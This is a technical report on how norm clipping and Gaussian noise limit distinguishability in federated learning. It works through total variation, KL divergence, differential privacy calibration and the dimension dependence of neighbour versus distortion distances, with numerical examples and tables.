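# Gaussian noise and norm clipping in federated learning: how they limit distinguishability, and how the limit depends on dimension

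## What do clipping and noise do to a client's weights, and which distributions are being compared?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Each participant, or client (such as a phone or a hospital), trains a copy of the model on its own data. It then sends its weights, the long list of numbers that make up the model, or the changes in them to a central server, which merges what it receives into a shared model. Nothing else leaves the client. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect.

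A client's weights can reveal information about its training data even if the data never leaves the device. Clipping and Gaussian noise limit how much an observer can learn from those weights. Clipping caps the length of the client's contribution, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The difficulty of telling which data produced the noisy weights can be described as a distance between probability distributions. The literature uses that term for at least three different comparisons, and adding noise does not change all of them in the same direction.

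### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current weights. Each client then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It splits its records into small batches, computes the gradient for each batch (how the model's error would change with each weight), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It may go over its data several times before uploading the new weights. The server averages the uploads, counting each client in proportion to its number of records, and uses the average as the starting weights for the next round. A client can instead upload the change in its weights, because the server has the starting weights and can compute the same average. Either way, the upload is a long vector with one entry per weight. In experiments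 by McMahan, Moore and colleagues, one small digit-recognition network had 199,210 weights and another had 1,663,370.

An upload leaks information because it is computed from the client's data, and an observer can sometimes work backwards from the upload to the data. If a text model represents a message only by which words occur in it, the nonzero entries of the gradient reveal the words the user typed. If only one picture in a batch activates a certain neuron in an image model's first layer, the gradient for that neuron's incoming weights is the picture multiplied by some number. The gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant that the neuron adds) is the same number, so dividing the first gradient by the second returns the picture exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, subtract each picture they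 find in this way and look again. They recover 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 pictures from a single round, by observation alone. Their attack targets uploads that consist of one gradient. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds or use generative models to improve the reconstruction.

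*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes four kinds of observer. Whoever controls the server can inspect every upload. A client sees the broadcast weights in the rounds it joins. Engineers and analysts may see models from several training runs. Users of the finished model, possibly on hundreds of millions of devices, can query it or, on a fully compromised device, read its weights. Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, trust the server and consider a fifth observer, an outsider who eavesdrops on uploads and broadcasts. Protection against one observer may fail against another, and federated averaging alone provides no formal privacy guarantee against any of them.

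### Clipping and noise on a vector of three weights

Write w for the vector that a client would send, and ‖w‖ for its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Clipping with clip norm C replaces w by

w / max(1, ‖w‖/C).

If the length of w is at most C, the denominator is 1 and w stays the same. If w is longer, the division shrinks it to length C. The next step adds noise drawn from N(0, σ²I), so each weight gets an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

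The weight vector w = (0.6, −0.8, 2.4) has length √(0.36 + 0.64 + 5.76) = 2.6. If C is 1.3, clipping divides every weight by ‖w‖/C = 2 and gives (0.3, −0.4, 1.2). Noise with σ = 0.5 might be (0.4, −0.1, −0.6), in which case the client releases (0.7, −0.5, 0.6). Clipping keeps the proportions between the weights, but the noise changes them, so the third weight, which was four times the first, is now smaller than the first. Clipping would not change the vector (0.3, 0.4, 0), because its length, 0.5, is less than C.

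Limiting distinguishability requires both clipping and noise. Clipping is deterministic, so without noise, two datasets that lead to different clipped vectors remain perfectly distinguishable. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* that a neural network's updates generally have no length limit known in advance. Without clipping, an unusually long update would stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

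Papers differ in where they apply clipping and noise. In the scheme of Wei and colleagues, each client clips its own weights and adds noise to them before the upload, so even the server receives only noisy weights. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues have each client clip the change in its weights, and they add noise to the average. In *CRFL*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), the server averages first, then clips the shared model and adds noise to it. The formula is the same in each case, but w is a different vector, and different parties have already seen it without noise.

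### How an observer tells two distributions apart

Because the noise is random, a dataset determines only a probability distribution over possible releases. Privacy then depends on how well an observer can do in a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, P and Q, and draws one release from the chosen distribution. The observer, who knows both distributions, sees the release and must guess which distribution it came from.

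The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event A. It equals the observer's best possible advantage in the game. To achieve it, the observer finds the event A for which P(A) exceeds Q(A) by the most, then guesses P if the release falls in A and Q otherwise. This guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50 per cent at TV = 0, 60 per cent at TV = 0.2 and 100 per cent at TV = 1. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, state equivalently that the observer's rates of false alarms and misses must add up to at least 1 − TV. This makes TV relevant to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) starts from the same test between two datasets but keeps the whole curve of achievable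 error rates instead of reducing it to a single number, as TV does.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average over draws from P of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x). It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. KL adds up over independent coordinates, which makes it convenient for weight vectors, since they have many coordinates. TV does not add up this way. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time under P and 40 per cent under Q, a single toss has a TV of 0.2 and a KL of 0.081. For three tosses, KL triples to 0.243, while TV rises only to 0.296. Ghazi and Issa mention KL as a simple way to bound TV, and much of the literature uses it for this.

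### Neighbouring datasets, sensitivity and differential privacy

In privacy research, the two datasets to tell apart in the game are neighbours, meaning they differ in one unit. The unit can be one training example (record level) or everything one client holds (client level). McMahan, Ramage and colleagues chose the client level for phone keyboards, because one user may contribute thousands of examples and may type the same sensitive phrase several times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, find the record level suitable where a few institutions each hold a large dataset, as when hospitals want to protect individual patients. Some papers form the neighbour by removing the unit and others by replacing it. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, also describe a stricter variant, local differential privacy,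 in which any two inputs must be hard to tell apart.

The sensitivity Δ is the greatest Euclidean distance between the noiseless outputs of two neighbouring datasets. Clipping limits this distance. If the output is the sum of the clients' clipped vectors, removing one client moves the sum by at most C, and swapping one client for another moves it by at most 2C. For datasets that differ in one record, Wei and colleagues put the sensitivity of a client's upload at 2C divided by the client's number of records, which would make it very small for a client with much data. But their derivation treats the trained weights as the average of the weights that each record would produce by itself, which is not true of neural networks in general. Without that assumption, clipping guarantees only that changing one record moves the vector by at most 2C.

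Differential privacy turns the comparison into a guarantee. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, an event that has probability 10 per cent under one dataset has probability at most about 11 per cent, plus δ, under a neighbouring dataset. Published guarantees can be far looser. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues report ε = 4.6 for a language model, which allows an event to be about 100 times (e^4.6) as probable under one dataset as under its neighbour, plus δ.

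At ε = 0 the condition becomes TV ≤ δ. A small TV alone is a weak guarantee, because a server that published one client's entire dataset one time in twenty, and nothing otherwise, would have a TV of 0.05. Differential privacy excludes such schemes by keeping δ tiny and using ε to account for ordinary, gradual leakage. Fu and colleagues advise keeping δ below one over the number of records.

### Three comparisons under one name

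The neighbour distance compares the releases from two neighbouring datasets after the same training, clipping and noise. Noise is added to make this distance smaller, and more noise shrinks it further. Suppose the client with the clipped vector (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) would have arrived at (0.5, −0.4, 1.1) without one of its records. With no noise, an observer who knows both vectors can always tell which one was released. With σ = 0.5, the two distributions of possible releases overlap so much that the observer's best guess is right only about 59 per cent of the time.

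The distortion distance compares the weights before and after the noise is added, for the same data. *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) treats the weights as random even before the noise is added, with weight i following a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s_i. The noise doesn't change the mean, but it raises the variance from s_i² to s_i² + σ². The TV between these two distributions is zero without noise and grows with σ. The paper uses it to link privacy and accuracy: the more the protection changes the weights, the less an attacker learns and the less accurate the model tends to be.

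Noise therefore moves the released weights away from the original ones, contrary to the common statement that it brings them closer. It makes releases from two different datasets harder for an observer to tell apart, but it does not bring them closer in space. The centres of the two distributions do not change, and two individual noisy vectors are typically farther apart than the same vectors were before noise was added.

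Noise affects the two comparisons in opposite directions because of where it is added. Neighbours both go through the same random step, and by the data processing inequality, a random step that takes no account of the source cannot make the source easier to identify. When the original weights are compared with the released weights, only the released weights contain the noise, which creates a difference that was not there before.

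A third comparison, used in security, is between a model poisoned by a backdoor attack and the model that clean data would have produced. In a backdoor attack, malicious clients train on records with a planted pattern and a false label, so that the shared model later misclassifies inputs that carry the pattern. Xie and colleagues measure the distance between the two models as the KL divergence between their noisy versions. Both models are clipped and noised in the same way, so more noise shrinks this distance too. They use the distance to certify that a particular prediction would have been the same without the attack. They report that this generally takes less noise than a strong privacy guarantee does, so a model with such a certificate may still expose its clients' data.

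### Symbols

The same letters mean different things in different papers. C is the clip norm for Wei and colleagues, the share of clients in a round for McMahan, Moore and colleagues, and the number of classes for Xie and colleagues, who write the clip norm as ρ. Zhang, Gu and colleagues use n for the number of weights, K for the number of clients and σ_i for the spread of a weight before noise is added. This report uses a single set of symbols from here on.

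| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | clip norm: the greatest Euclidean length a vector may keep |
| σ | standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate |
| z | noise multiplier: σ/C, where σ is the noise on the sum of the clipped vectors |
| s_i | original spread: standard deviation of weight i before any noise |
| d | dimension: number of weights in the vector |
| n | number of clients |
| T | number of rounds |
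| Δ | sensitivity |

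## How distinguishable are two clipped vectors after Gaussian noise?

After a single noisy release, an observer's chance of telling which of two datasets a client trained on depends only on the distance between the two clipped vectors, measured in multiples of σ. Clipping caps this distance, and the cap does not depend on the number of weights in the model.

### The greatest distance between two clipped vectors

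The two datasets lead to clipped vectors v and v′, whose Euclidean distance is D = ‖v − v′‖. Neither vector is longer than C, so D is at most 2C, which it reaches when both vectors have length C and point in opposite directions.

The sensitivity of a single client's upload is therefore Δ = 2C. *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (Kim, Günlü and Schaefer, 2021) and *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) both use this value for clients that clip their own gradients and add noise before the upload. The formulas below also hold when noise is added to the sum of the clients' vectors, where Δ = C if the neighbouring dataset lacks one client.

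### Why the other d − 1 coordinates carry no information

When Gaussian noise has the same σ on every weight, its density at a point depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change the distribution. We can therefore rotate the axes so that the first is parallel to the line from v′ to v. The two vectors then differ only in their first entry, by D.

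Each of the other d − 1 coordinates of the release now has the same distribution whichever vector the client started from. The noise on them is also independent of the noise on the first coordinate, so the observer can ignore them without losing any information about which vector it was. In a large model, nearly all of the noise lies in these ignored coordinates, where it doesn't make the two vectors harder to tell apart. The observer only has to decide which of two bell curves the first coordinate came from. Both curves have standard deviation σ, and their centres are D apart.

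The best guess is the nearer centre. It fails if the noise pushes the number past the midpoint, a push of more than D/2 towards the other centre. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies below t. The guess then fails with probability Φ(−D/2σ) and succeeds with probability Φ(D/2σ). Since the best guess succeeds with probability (1 + TV)/2,

TV = 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1.

This value is exact. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2020), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that the TV between two Gaussians has no known closed form in general, but it does have one when they share the same covariance, as they do here. The formula they quote also allows noise of different sizes in different directions, because it divides the difference in each direction by the size of the noise there.

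TV increases with D, so for any pair of clipped vectors it is at most its value at D = Δ. For Δ = 2C, this bound is 2Φ(C/σ) − 1, which does not depend on the dimension d.

The vectors (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) and (0.5, −0.4, 1.1) from the earlier example are 0.224 apart. With σ = 0.5 their TV is 0.18, which corresponds to the observer's 59 per cent success rate in that example. But a clip norm of 1.3 also allows pairs that are 2.6 apart, and for those the same noise leaves a TV of 0.99. A guarantee has to cover these worst-case pairs, and reducing their TV to 0.38 would require σ = 2.6, twice the clip norm.

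The calculation assumes that the observer knows both v and v′. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) describes this kind of adversary, who knows the training procedure and every record except one, and tests whether a particular candidate was the missing record. An observer who knows less can do no better, so the bound applies to them too. The bound also holds when training is random. If a dataset can lead to many different vectors, the distribution of releases is an average over them, and averaging cannot raise TV above its value for the worst pair in the ball.

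### Adding up the evidence weight by weight

A model with more weights does not necessarily reveal more, even though every weight may differ slightly between v and v′ in the original, unrotated coordinates, and each difference gives the observer some evidence.

KL shows why it need not. Let u_i be the difference between v and v′ in weight i. For that weight alone, the KL between the two noisy values is u_i²/(2σ²). The noise is independent from weight to weight, so the terms add up:

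KL = Σ u_i²/(2σ²) = D²/(2σ²).

Each weight that differs between the two vectors adds to the evidence for telling them apart. The total evidence is the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors divided by 2σ². Clipping limits that squared distance to 4C², so the total can't exceed 2C²/σ². This bound stays the same in a larger model, so each weight can contribute less on average.

Suppose the digit-recognition network with 199,210 weights is trained with C = 1 and σ = 2, and two clipped vectors lie 2 apart, the greatest possible distance. If the difference is spread evenly over all the weights, each weight differs by 0.0045. For an observer who sees only one weight, the TV is 0.0009, so guessing between the vectors is hardly better than tossing a coin. For an observer who sees all the weights, the TV is 0.38, and it would be the same if the entire difference were in one weight.

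Adding up the TVs of the individual weights instead would give 178, which is a valid upper bound but uninformative, because TV can't exceed 1. In this example, the sum grows with √d while the true TV stays constant. An analysis that treats the weights one at a time can therefore show a dependence on dimension that the release does not have.

KL also gives a simple bound on TV through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which here becomes TV ≤ D/(2σ). For small D, the exact value is about 0.4 D/σ, so the bound is too high by about a quarter. At D = 2σ, the exact value is 0.68, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

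*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) analyzes the privacy loss, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the released value, which measures how strongly that release points to one dataset over the other. Under Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean η = D²/(2σ²), which is the KL, and variance 2η. The KL therefore determines the whole distribution of the privacy loss, and D/σ is enough to calculate the probability of evidence of any given strength. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) states that the parameter ρ of zero-concentrated differential privacy, another privacy measure, has the same form for Gaussian noise, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

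### When the number of weights comes back

The dimension cancels because clipping and noise both go by Euclidean length. If either works differently, d can return.

If the client clips each weight separately to the range from −c to c and does not limit the length of the vector, two clipped vectors can differ by up to 2c in every weight, so the distance Δ between them is at most 2c√d. To keep Δ/σ fixed at this maximum distance, σ must grow in proportion to √d. With c = 0.01, the maximum Δ is 8.9 for the network of 199,210 weights and 25.8 for the one of 1,663,370 weights, so the larger network needs 2.9 times as much noise on each weight for the same guarantee.

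This case arises in Balle and Wang's experiment on private averages, where they average n vectors whose coordinates can each vary by 1, which gives a sensitivity of √d/n. The sensitivity depends on d because the vectors lie in a cube, and the opposite corners of a cube with fixed side length get farther apart as dimensions are added. A ball of fixed radius has the same diameter in every dimension. A client that applies both the norm limit C and the coordinate limit c can use the smaller of 2C and 2c√d to bound the distance between two clipped vectors.

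**Clipping by layer.** A client may clip each layer of a neural network separately, with clip norm C_l for layer l. The whole vector then has length at most √(ΣC_l²), because squared lengths add up across layers. Three layers with clip norms of 1, 2 and 2 give a total of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so Δ = 2 × 3 = 6. The bound depends on the number of layers and their clip norms, but not on the number of weights in each layer. If all L layers have the same clip norm, the total grows with √L. The client can prevent this by fixing the total at C and setting the layer norms to match, for instance by giving each layer C/√L.

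Setting the noise for each layer as if that layer were the only release is a mistake, because the observer sees every layer. In the example, noise of 2, 4 and 4 on the three layers gives each one a ratio Δ/σ of 1 and a TV of 0.38. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves, again by rotation, that separate Gaussian releases with ratios μ₁, μ₂ and so on are together as revealing as one release with ratio √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). The three layers together therefore have a ratio of √3 = 1.73 and a TV of 0.61. The same rule also matters for repeated rounds.

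Laplace noise, the other common choice in differential privacy, has a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b) for some scale b, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The evidence from one weight is at most |u_i|/b, so the evidence from all weights is at most Σ|u_i|/b. This bound gives a guarantee with δ = 0, which is impossible with Gaussian noise because an extreme Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily strong evidence.

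The guarantee for Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute differences, which Euclidean clipping controls only loosely. If two vectors a Euclidean distance of 2C apart differ in only one weight, the sum is 2C. If the difference is spread evenly over d weights, each differs by 2C/√d and the sum is 2C√d. In Balle and Wang's averaging experiment, the sensitivities are √d/n for Gaussian noise and d/n for Laplace noise.

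With C = 1 and a target of ε = 1, Laplace noise on a single weight needs a standard deviation of 2.8, while Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ needs about 7.5. The two standard deviations are equal at about seven weights. At 199,210 weights, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 1,260 on each weight, while Gaussian noise still needs about 7.5.

Much of this gap arises because δ = 0 requires the limit to hold for every possible release, even an extremely improbable one in which the noise on all 199,210 weights makes the same dataset look more likely. If the client accepts a small positive δ, most of the evidence from different weights averages out under Laplace noise too, and the factor √d disappears.

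### From distance to ε and δ

Most papers state their guarantees as an ε and a δ, so σ has to be chosen to meet them. The textbook rule, which Balle and Wang call the classical Gaussian mechanism, is

σ ≥ Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for ε and δ between 0 and 1.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root is 4.84, so ε = 0.5 requires σ = 9.7Δ. The proof requires enough noise that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, then estimates this probability with a convenient approximation. Both steps make σ larger than necessary when ε is small.

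The rule applies only for ε below 1. It makes ε proportional to Δ/σ, but the mean privacy loss for the worst pair is Δ²/(2σ²), which grows with the square of that ratio. The squared term hardly matters when the ratio is small, but it dominates when the ratio is large, and the rule then gives too little noise. Balle and Wang prove that for large ε, at any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). Any rule that shrinks σ in proportion to 1/ε eventually violates this bound as ε grows.

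They replace the rule with an exact condition. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

The first term is the probability, under one dataset, that the privacy loss reaches ε. The second is e^ε times the probability of the same releases under the neighbouring dataset. If the inequality holds for these releases, it holds for every other set. At ε = 0 the left side becomes 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, the total variation distance for the worst pair. A numerical search quickly finds the smallest σ that satisfies the inequality. For ε close to 1, Balle and Wang report that their calibration cuts the noise variance by a factor of 1.4 or more.

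At δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule happens to give enough noise for ε up to about 8.4. Above that, it overstates the privacy, slightly at first. Noise calibrated with the rule for ε = 24 gives ε = 33, a weaker guarantee.

Lim and colleagues use the rule outside its range. They prove that clipping gives Δ = 2C, but they state the rule without the limit on ε and run experiments at ε = 4, 8 and 10. They set δ = 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of users, which is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ for their 5,551 users. By the exact condition, the noise they prescribe is more than enough at ε = 4 and just enough at ε = 8. At ε = 10 it is slightly too little, and each noisy training step has an ε of about 10.6. The error is harmless at this size, but a user can't tell from the rule alone when it would become harmful.

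### One parameter for the whole guarantee

The exact condition depends on Δ and σ only through their ratio, Δ/σ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* uses this ratio as its measure of privacy and calls it μ. A release satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). The rotation argument reduces the problem to exactly this one-dimensional test, so for Gaussian noise μ = Δ/σ fully describes how distinguishable the outputs can be.

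The table gives the worst case for five ratios. The second column applies to a client that adds noise to its own vector, so Δ = 2C. The fifth column gives the share of true members that a membership inference attack can identify if it wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of non-members. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists the TVs and detection rates up to μ = 2, and Kulynych and Honkela list the values of ε. The last row follows from the same formulas.

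| μ = Δ/σ | σ when Δ = 2C | TV | Best guess is right | Members found at 1% false alarms | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20C | 0.040 | 52% | 1.3% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 4C | 0.197 | 60% | 3.4% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2C | 0.383 | 69% | 9.2% | 4.4 |
| 2 | C | 0.683 | 84% | 37% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.4C | 0.988 | 99% | 99.6% | 33 |

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private, since at μ = 3 an observer can keep the rates of both false alarms and misses down to 7 per cent. By that standard, a client that protects its own vector must add noise to each weight with a standard deviation at least twice the maximum length of the whole vector. This heavy noise requirement explains much of the interest in adding noise to a sum over many clients instead.

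TV alone can make a release look safer than it is. At μ = 1, the best guess is right 69 per cent of the time, but an observer may choose to guess only when the evidence is strong. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that an attack with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can flag members about 9 times as often as non-members at this μ. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the factor is 55. Such an attack finds very few members, but it is nearly always right when it flags someone.

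A single pair (ε, δ), by contrast, overstates how much an attack could reveal. Gomez and colleagues examine an image classifier trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which clips the gradient of each training example and adds noise at every step. Its guarantee is ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This pair alone implies only that an attack with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate identifies at most about 99.9 per cent of the training examples. The full analysis gives μ = 1.57 and a limit of 61 per cent. The pair is correct, but its limit is looser because it also has to cover procedures that leak far more than Gaussian noise does.

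Values of ε at different δ are not comparable. A Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, so despite its larger ε it is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which has μ = 1.31. Gomez and colleagues therefore want papers to report μ. Existing recommendations for acceptable privacy mostly use ε with δ = 0. To convert these to μ, Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule. No exact conversion exists, so they chose this convention after comparing several measures of risk.

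### Halving the clip norm or doubling the noise

If C = 1 and σ = 2, then Δ = 2 and μ = 1. Either halving C to 0.5 or doubling σ to 4 lowers μ to 0.5, which reduces the worst-case TV from 0.38 to 0.20 and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 4.4 to 2.0. Doing both lowers μ to 0.25, the TV to 0.10 and ε to 0.93. Halving both C and σ leaves μ at 1, so the TV and ε don't change.

Multiplying every release by a known nonzero number doesn't change how distinguishable the releases are, because an observer can undo it. Devroye and colleagues point out that a reversible transformation of this kind leaves total variation distance (TV) unchanged. Dividing every release by C turns a clip norm of C with noise σ into a clip norm of 1 with noise σ/C, so the limit on distinguishability depends on C and σ only through their ratio. Kim and colleagues write the noise on each coordinate as a multiple of C. Their condition on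 that multiple contains neither C nor d, although d appears in their separate bound on how well the model learns.

Halving μ by adding noise gives the same guarantee as halving it by lowering the clip norm C, but the two methods affect different vectors. More noise makes every pair of vectors harder to tell apart, while a lower C shortens only the vectors longer than the new C. If v and v′ both have length 0.3, lowering C from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change them, and an observer who knows them can distinguish their releases as well as before. The guarantee improves because clipping now excludes the most distant pairs, which were the easiest to distinguish.

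## How far does noise move the released weights from the originals?

At a fixed clip norm and noise level, the distortion distance between the original and released weights grows with the number of weights. In a large model, the distance comes close to its maximum even when the noise is far too weak to protect anyone. Some papers nevertheless use this distance to measure privacy.

### A wider cloud with the same centre

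In the model of Zhang, Gu and colleagues, the original weights are independent Gaussian numbers with spreads s_i. Adding noise widens the distribution of weight vectors without moving its centre, so an observer can judge whether a vector contains noise only by its distance from the centre.

The TV distance therefore depends on how large the noise is relative to the existing spread. If training were perfectly repeatable, every s_i would be zero and the TV distance would be 1 for any amount of noise, since a noisy vector would practically never land on the one original point. If the s_i are large, the same noise barely changes the distribution. The model is a simplification, because real trained weights depend on one another and need not follow a bell curve.

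### How small changes add up over many weights

Let λ_i = σ²/s_i² be the relative increase in the variance of weight i, so that λ_i = 0.01 means one per cent more variance. Combine these increases into a single number,

q = √(Σλ_i²) = σ²√(Σ1/s_i⁴).

Devroye and colleagues prove a theorem about any two Gaussians with the same mean, which for added noise becomes

min(1, q)/100 ≤ TV ≤ 1.5 · min(1, q).

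The two limits are a factor of 150 apart, and the theorem's authors note that they did not try to optimise the constants.

The upper limit follows from the KL between the released and the original weights, which is ½Σ(λ_i − ln(1 + λ_i)). Each term in the sum is at most λ_i², so the KL is at most q²/2 and, by Pinsker's inequality, the TV is at most q/2. When every λ_i is positive, each term is at most λ_i²/2, which lowers the limit on the TV to q/√8, or about 0.35q. The constant 1.5 covers pairs in which the second Gaussian is much narrower than the first, which added noise cannot cause.

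The proof of the lower limit treats three cases. If the noise raises some weight's variance by 10 per cent or more, that weight alone has a TV of at least 0.01. The whole vector can't have less, because an observer is free to ignore the other weights. If every increase is below 10 per cent and q is at most 0.17, a direct estimate of the likelihood ratio gives

TV ≥ q/6 − q²/8 − (e^(q²) − 1)/2,

which is more than q/100. If every increase is below 10 per cent but q exceeds 0.17, the observer can ignore weights until the q of the remaining ones lies between 0.1 and 0.17. The same estimate then gives at least 0.01.

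When all weights have the same spread s, q = √d · σ²/s². The factor √d reflects how small changes accumulate across weights. Suppose the noise raises the variance of every weight by one part in ten thousand. An observer who sees a single weight has almost no chance of noticing, because the TV is about 0.00002. An observer who sees all the weights and knows the centre can average their squared deviations, and the random error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With a million weights, the random error is 0.14 per cent, while the noise shifts the average by 0.01 per cent. The shift is still hard to detect, but the TV is 0.028, more than a thousand times as large as for one weight. With 100 million weights, the TV is 0.28.

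The neighbour distance does not grow like this, because clipping limits the total difference between two vectors regardless of how many weights they have. Each additional weight receives noise with the full standard deviation σ, so it increases the total noise and gives the observer more evidence that noise is present.

With equal spreads, the likelihood ratio depends only on a vector's distance from the centre, so a one-dimensional calculation gives the TV. Unequal spreads are harder. Before 2025, the closed formulas were correct only up to a fixed factor, about 141 for the best of them. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives algorithms that reach any chosen relative accuracy. The algorithms transform the two Gaussians so that the coordinates become independent, divide each coordinate's range into finitely many intervals,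 and then apply a known method for independent discrete variables. Simple simulation is impractical when the TV is very small because it requires an enormous number of samples.

The new algorithms run in time polynomial in the dimension, but the leading term grows with the cube of the dimension, so they need at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for a network with a million weights. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have settled the question in principle, but the limits in terms of q remain the practical tool for large models.

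### Clipping makes the growth steeper

Neither Zhang, Gu and colleagues nor Devroye and colleagues use a clip norm. Combining their formulas with one takes a few lines and gives a stronger dependence on dimension than √d.

If every original vector has length at most C, the average squared length is at most C². This average equals ‖μ‖² + Σs_i², where μ is the centre of the cloud, so Σs_i² ≤ C² and the mean of s_i² over the d weights is at most C²/d. The function 1/x² is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of 1/s_i⁴ is at least (d/C²)². Summing over d weights gives Σ1/s_i⁴ ≥ d³/C⁴, and hence

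q ≥ d^(3/2) · σ²/C².

A factor of √d comes from the accumulation over weights. The remaining factor of d appears because a fixed clip norm leaves each weight less room to vary in a larger model, so the same σ is larger relative to that variation. From the digit-recognition network with 199,210 weights to the one with 1,663,370, this lower limit on q rises 24-fold at the same C and σ, while the worst-case neighbour distance does not change.

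The inequality becomes an equality only if the centre is at zero and all spreads are equal. Training that reliably produces similar weights has a centre far from zero and small spreads, which makes q larger. If the centre accounts for 99 per cent of C², for example, q is at least 100 times the value above.

Clipped weights cannot be exactly Gaussian, because a Gaussian vector has some chance of exceeding any length. If s_i = C/√d for every weight and the centre is zero, about half of the vectors are slightly longer than C, and clipping moves them to length exactly C. Noise almost never produces a vector of exactly that length, so an observer could spot about half of the originals by their length alone, and the TV would be at least about 0.5 for any σ above zero. A slightly smaller spread avoids this. With a million weights, C = 1 and spreads one per cent below 0.001, the length is 0.99 give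 or take 0.0007, so clipping almost never changes a vector, and q changes by only two per cent.

The table uses this model with the rounded value s_i = 0.001. The last column gives the neighbour distance for the worst pair, two clipped vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | q | Distortion TV | TV of two opposite vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 1 |
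| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4 × 10⁹ | 1 | 0.38 |

At σ = 0.00001, the original and released weights have nearly the same distribution, and an observer can tell the two opposite vectors apart with practical certainty, since the probability of a wrong guess has more than two billion zeros after the decimal point. At σ = 0.0001, the distortion is almost complete, but the observer can still tell the opposite vectors apart with practical certainty. Both distances exceed 0.999 from σ = 0.0001 to about σ = 0.3, a 3,000-fold range.

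At σ = 2, the noise protects the worst pair, with a TV of 0.38. The noise vector then has length about 2,000, while the vector it hides has length at most 1, so the released weights are almost entirely noise. The distortion distance cannot reflect this because it already reaches its maximum at noise levels thousands of times lower.

### Leakage as a change in an attacker's beliefs

Zhang, Gu and colleagues link distortion to privacy through the beliefs of an attacker who follows the training protocol but studies the weights a client sends. The attacker starts with a prior probability for each dataset the client might hold, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing the weights. The *Bayesian privacy leakage* is the distance between the prior probabilities and the average of the updated ones over the weights the client might release.

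They measure this distance with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to the distribution halfway between them. Unlike KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and has an upper limit, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

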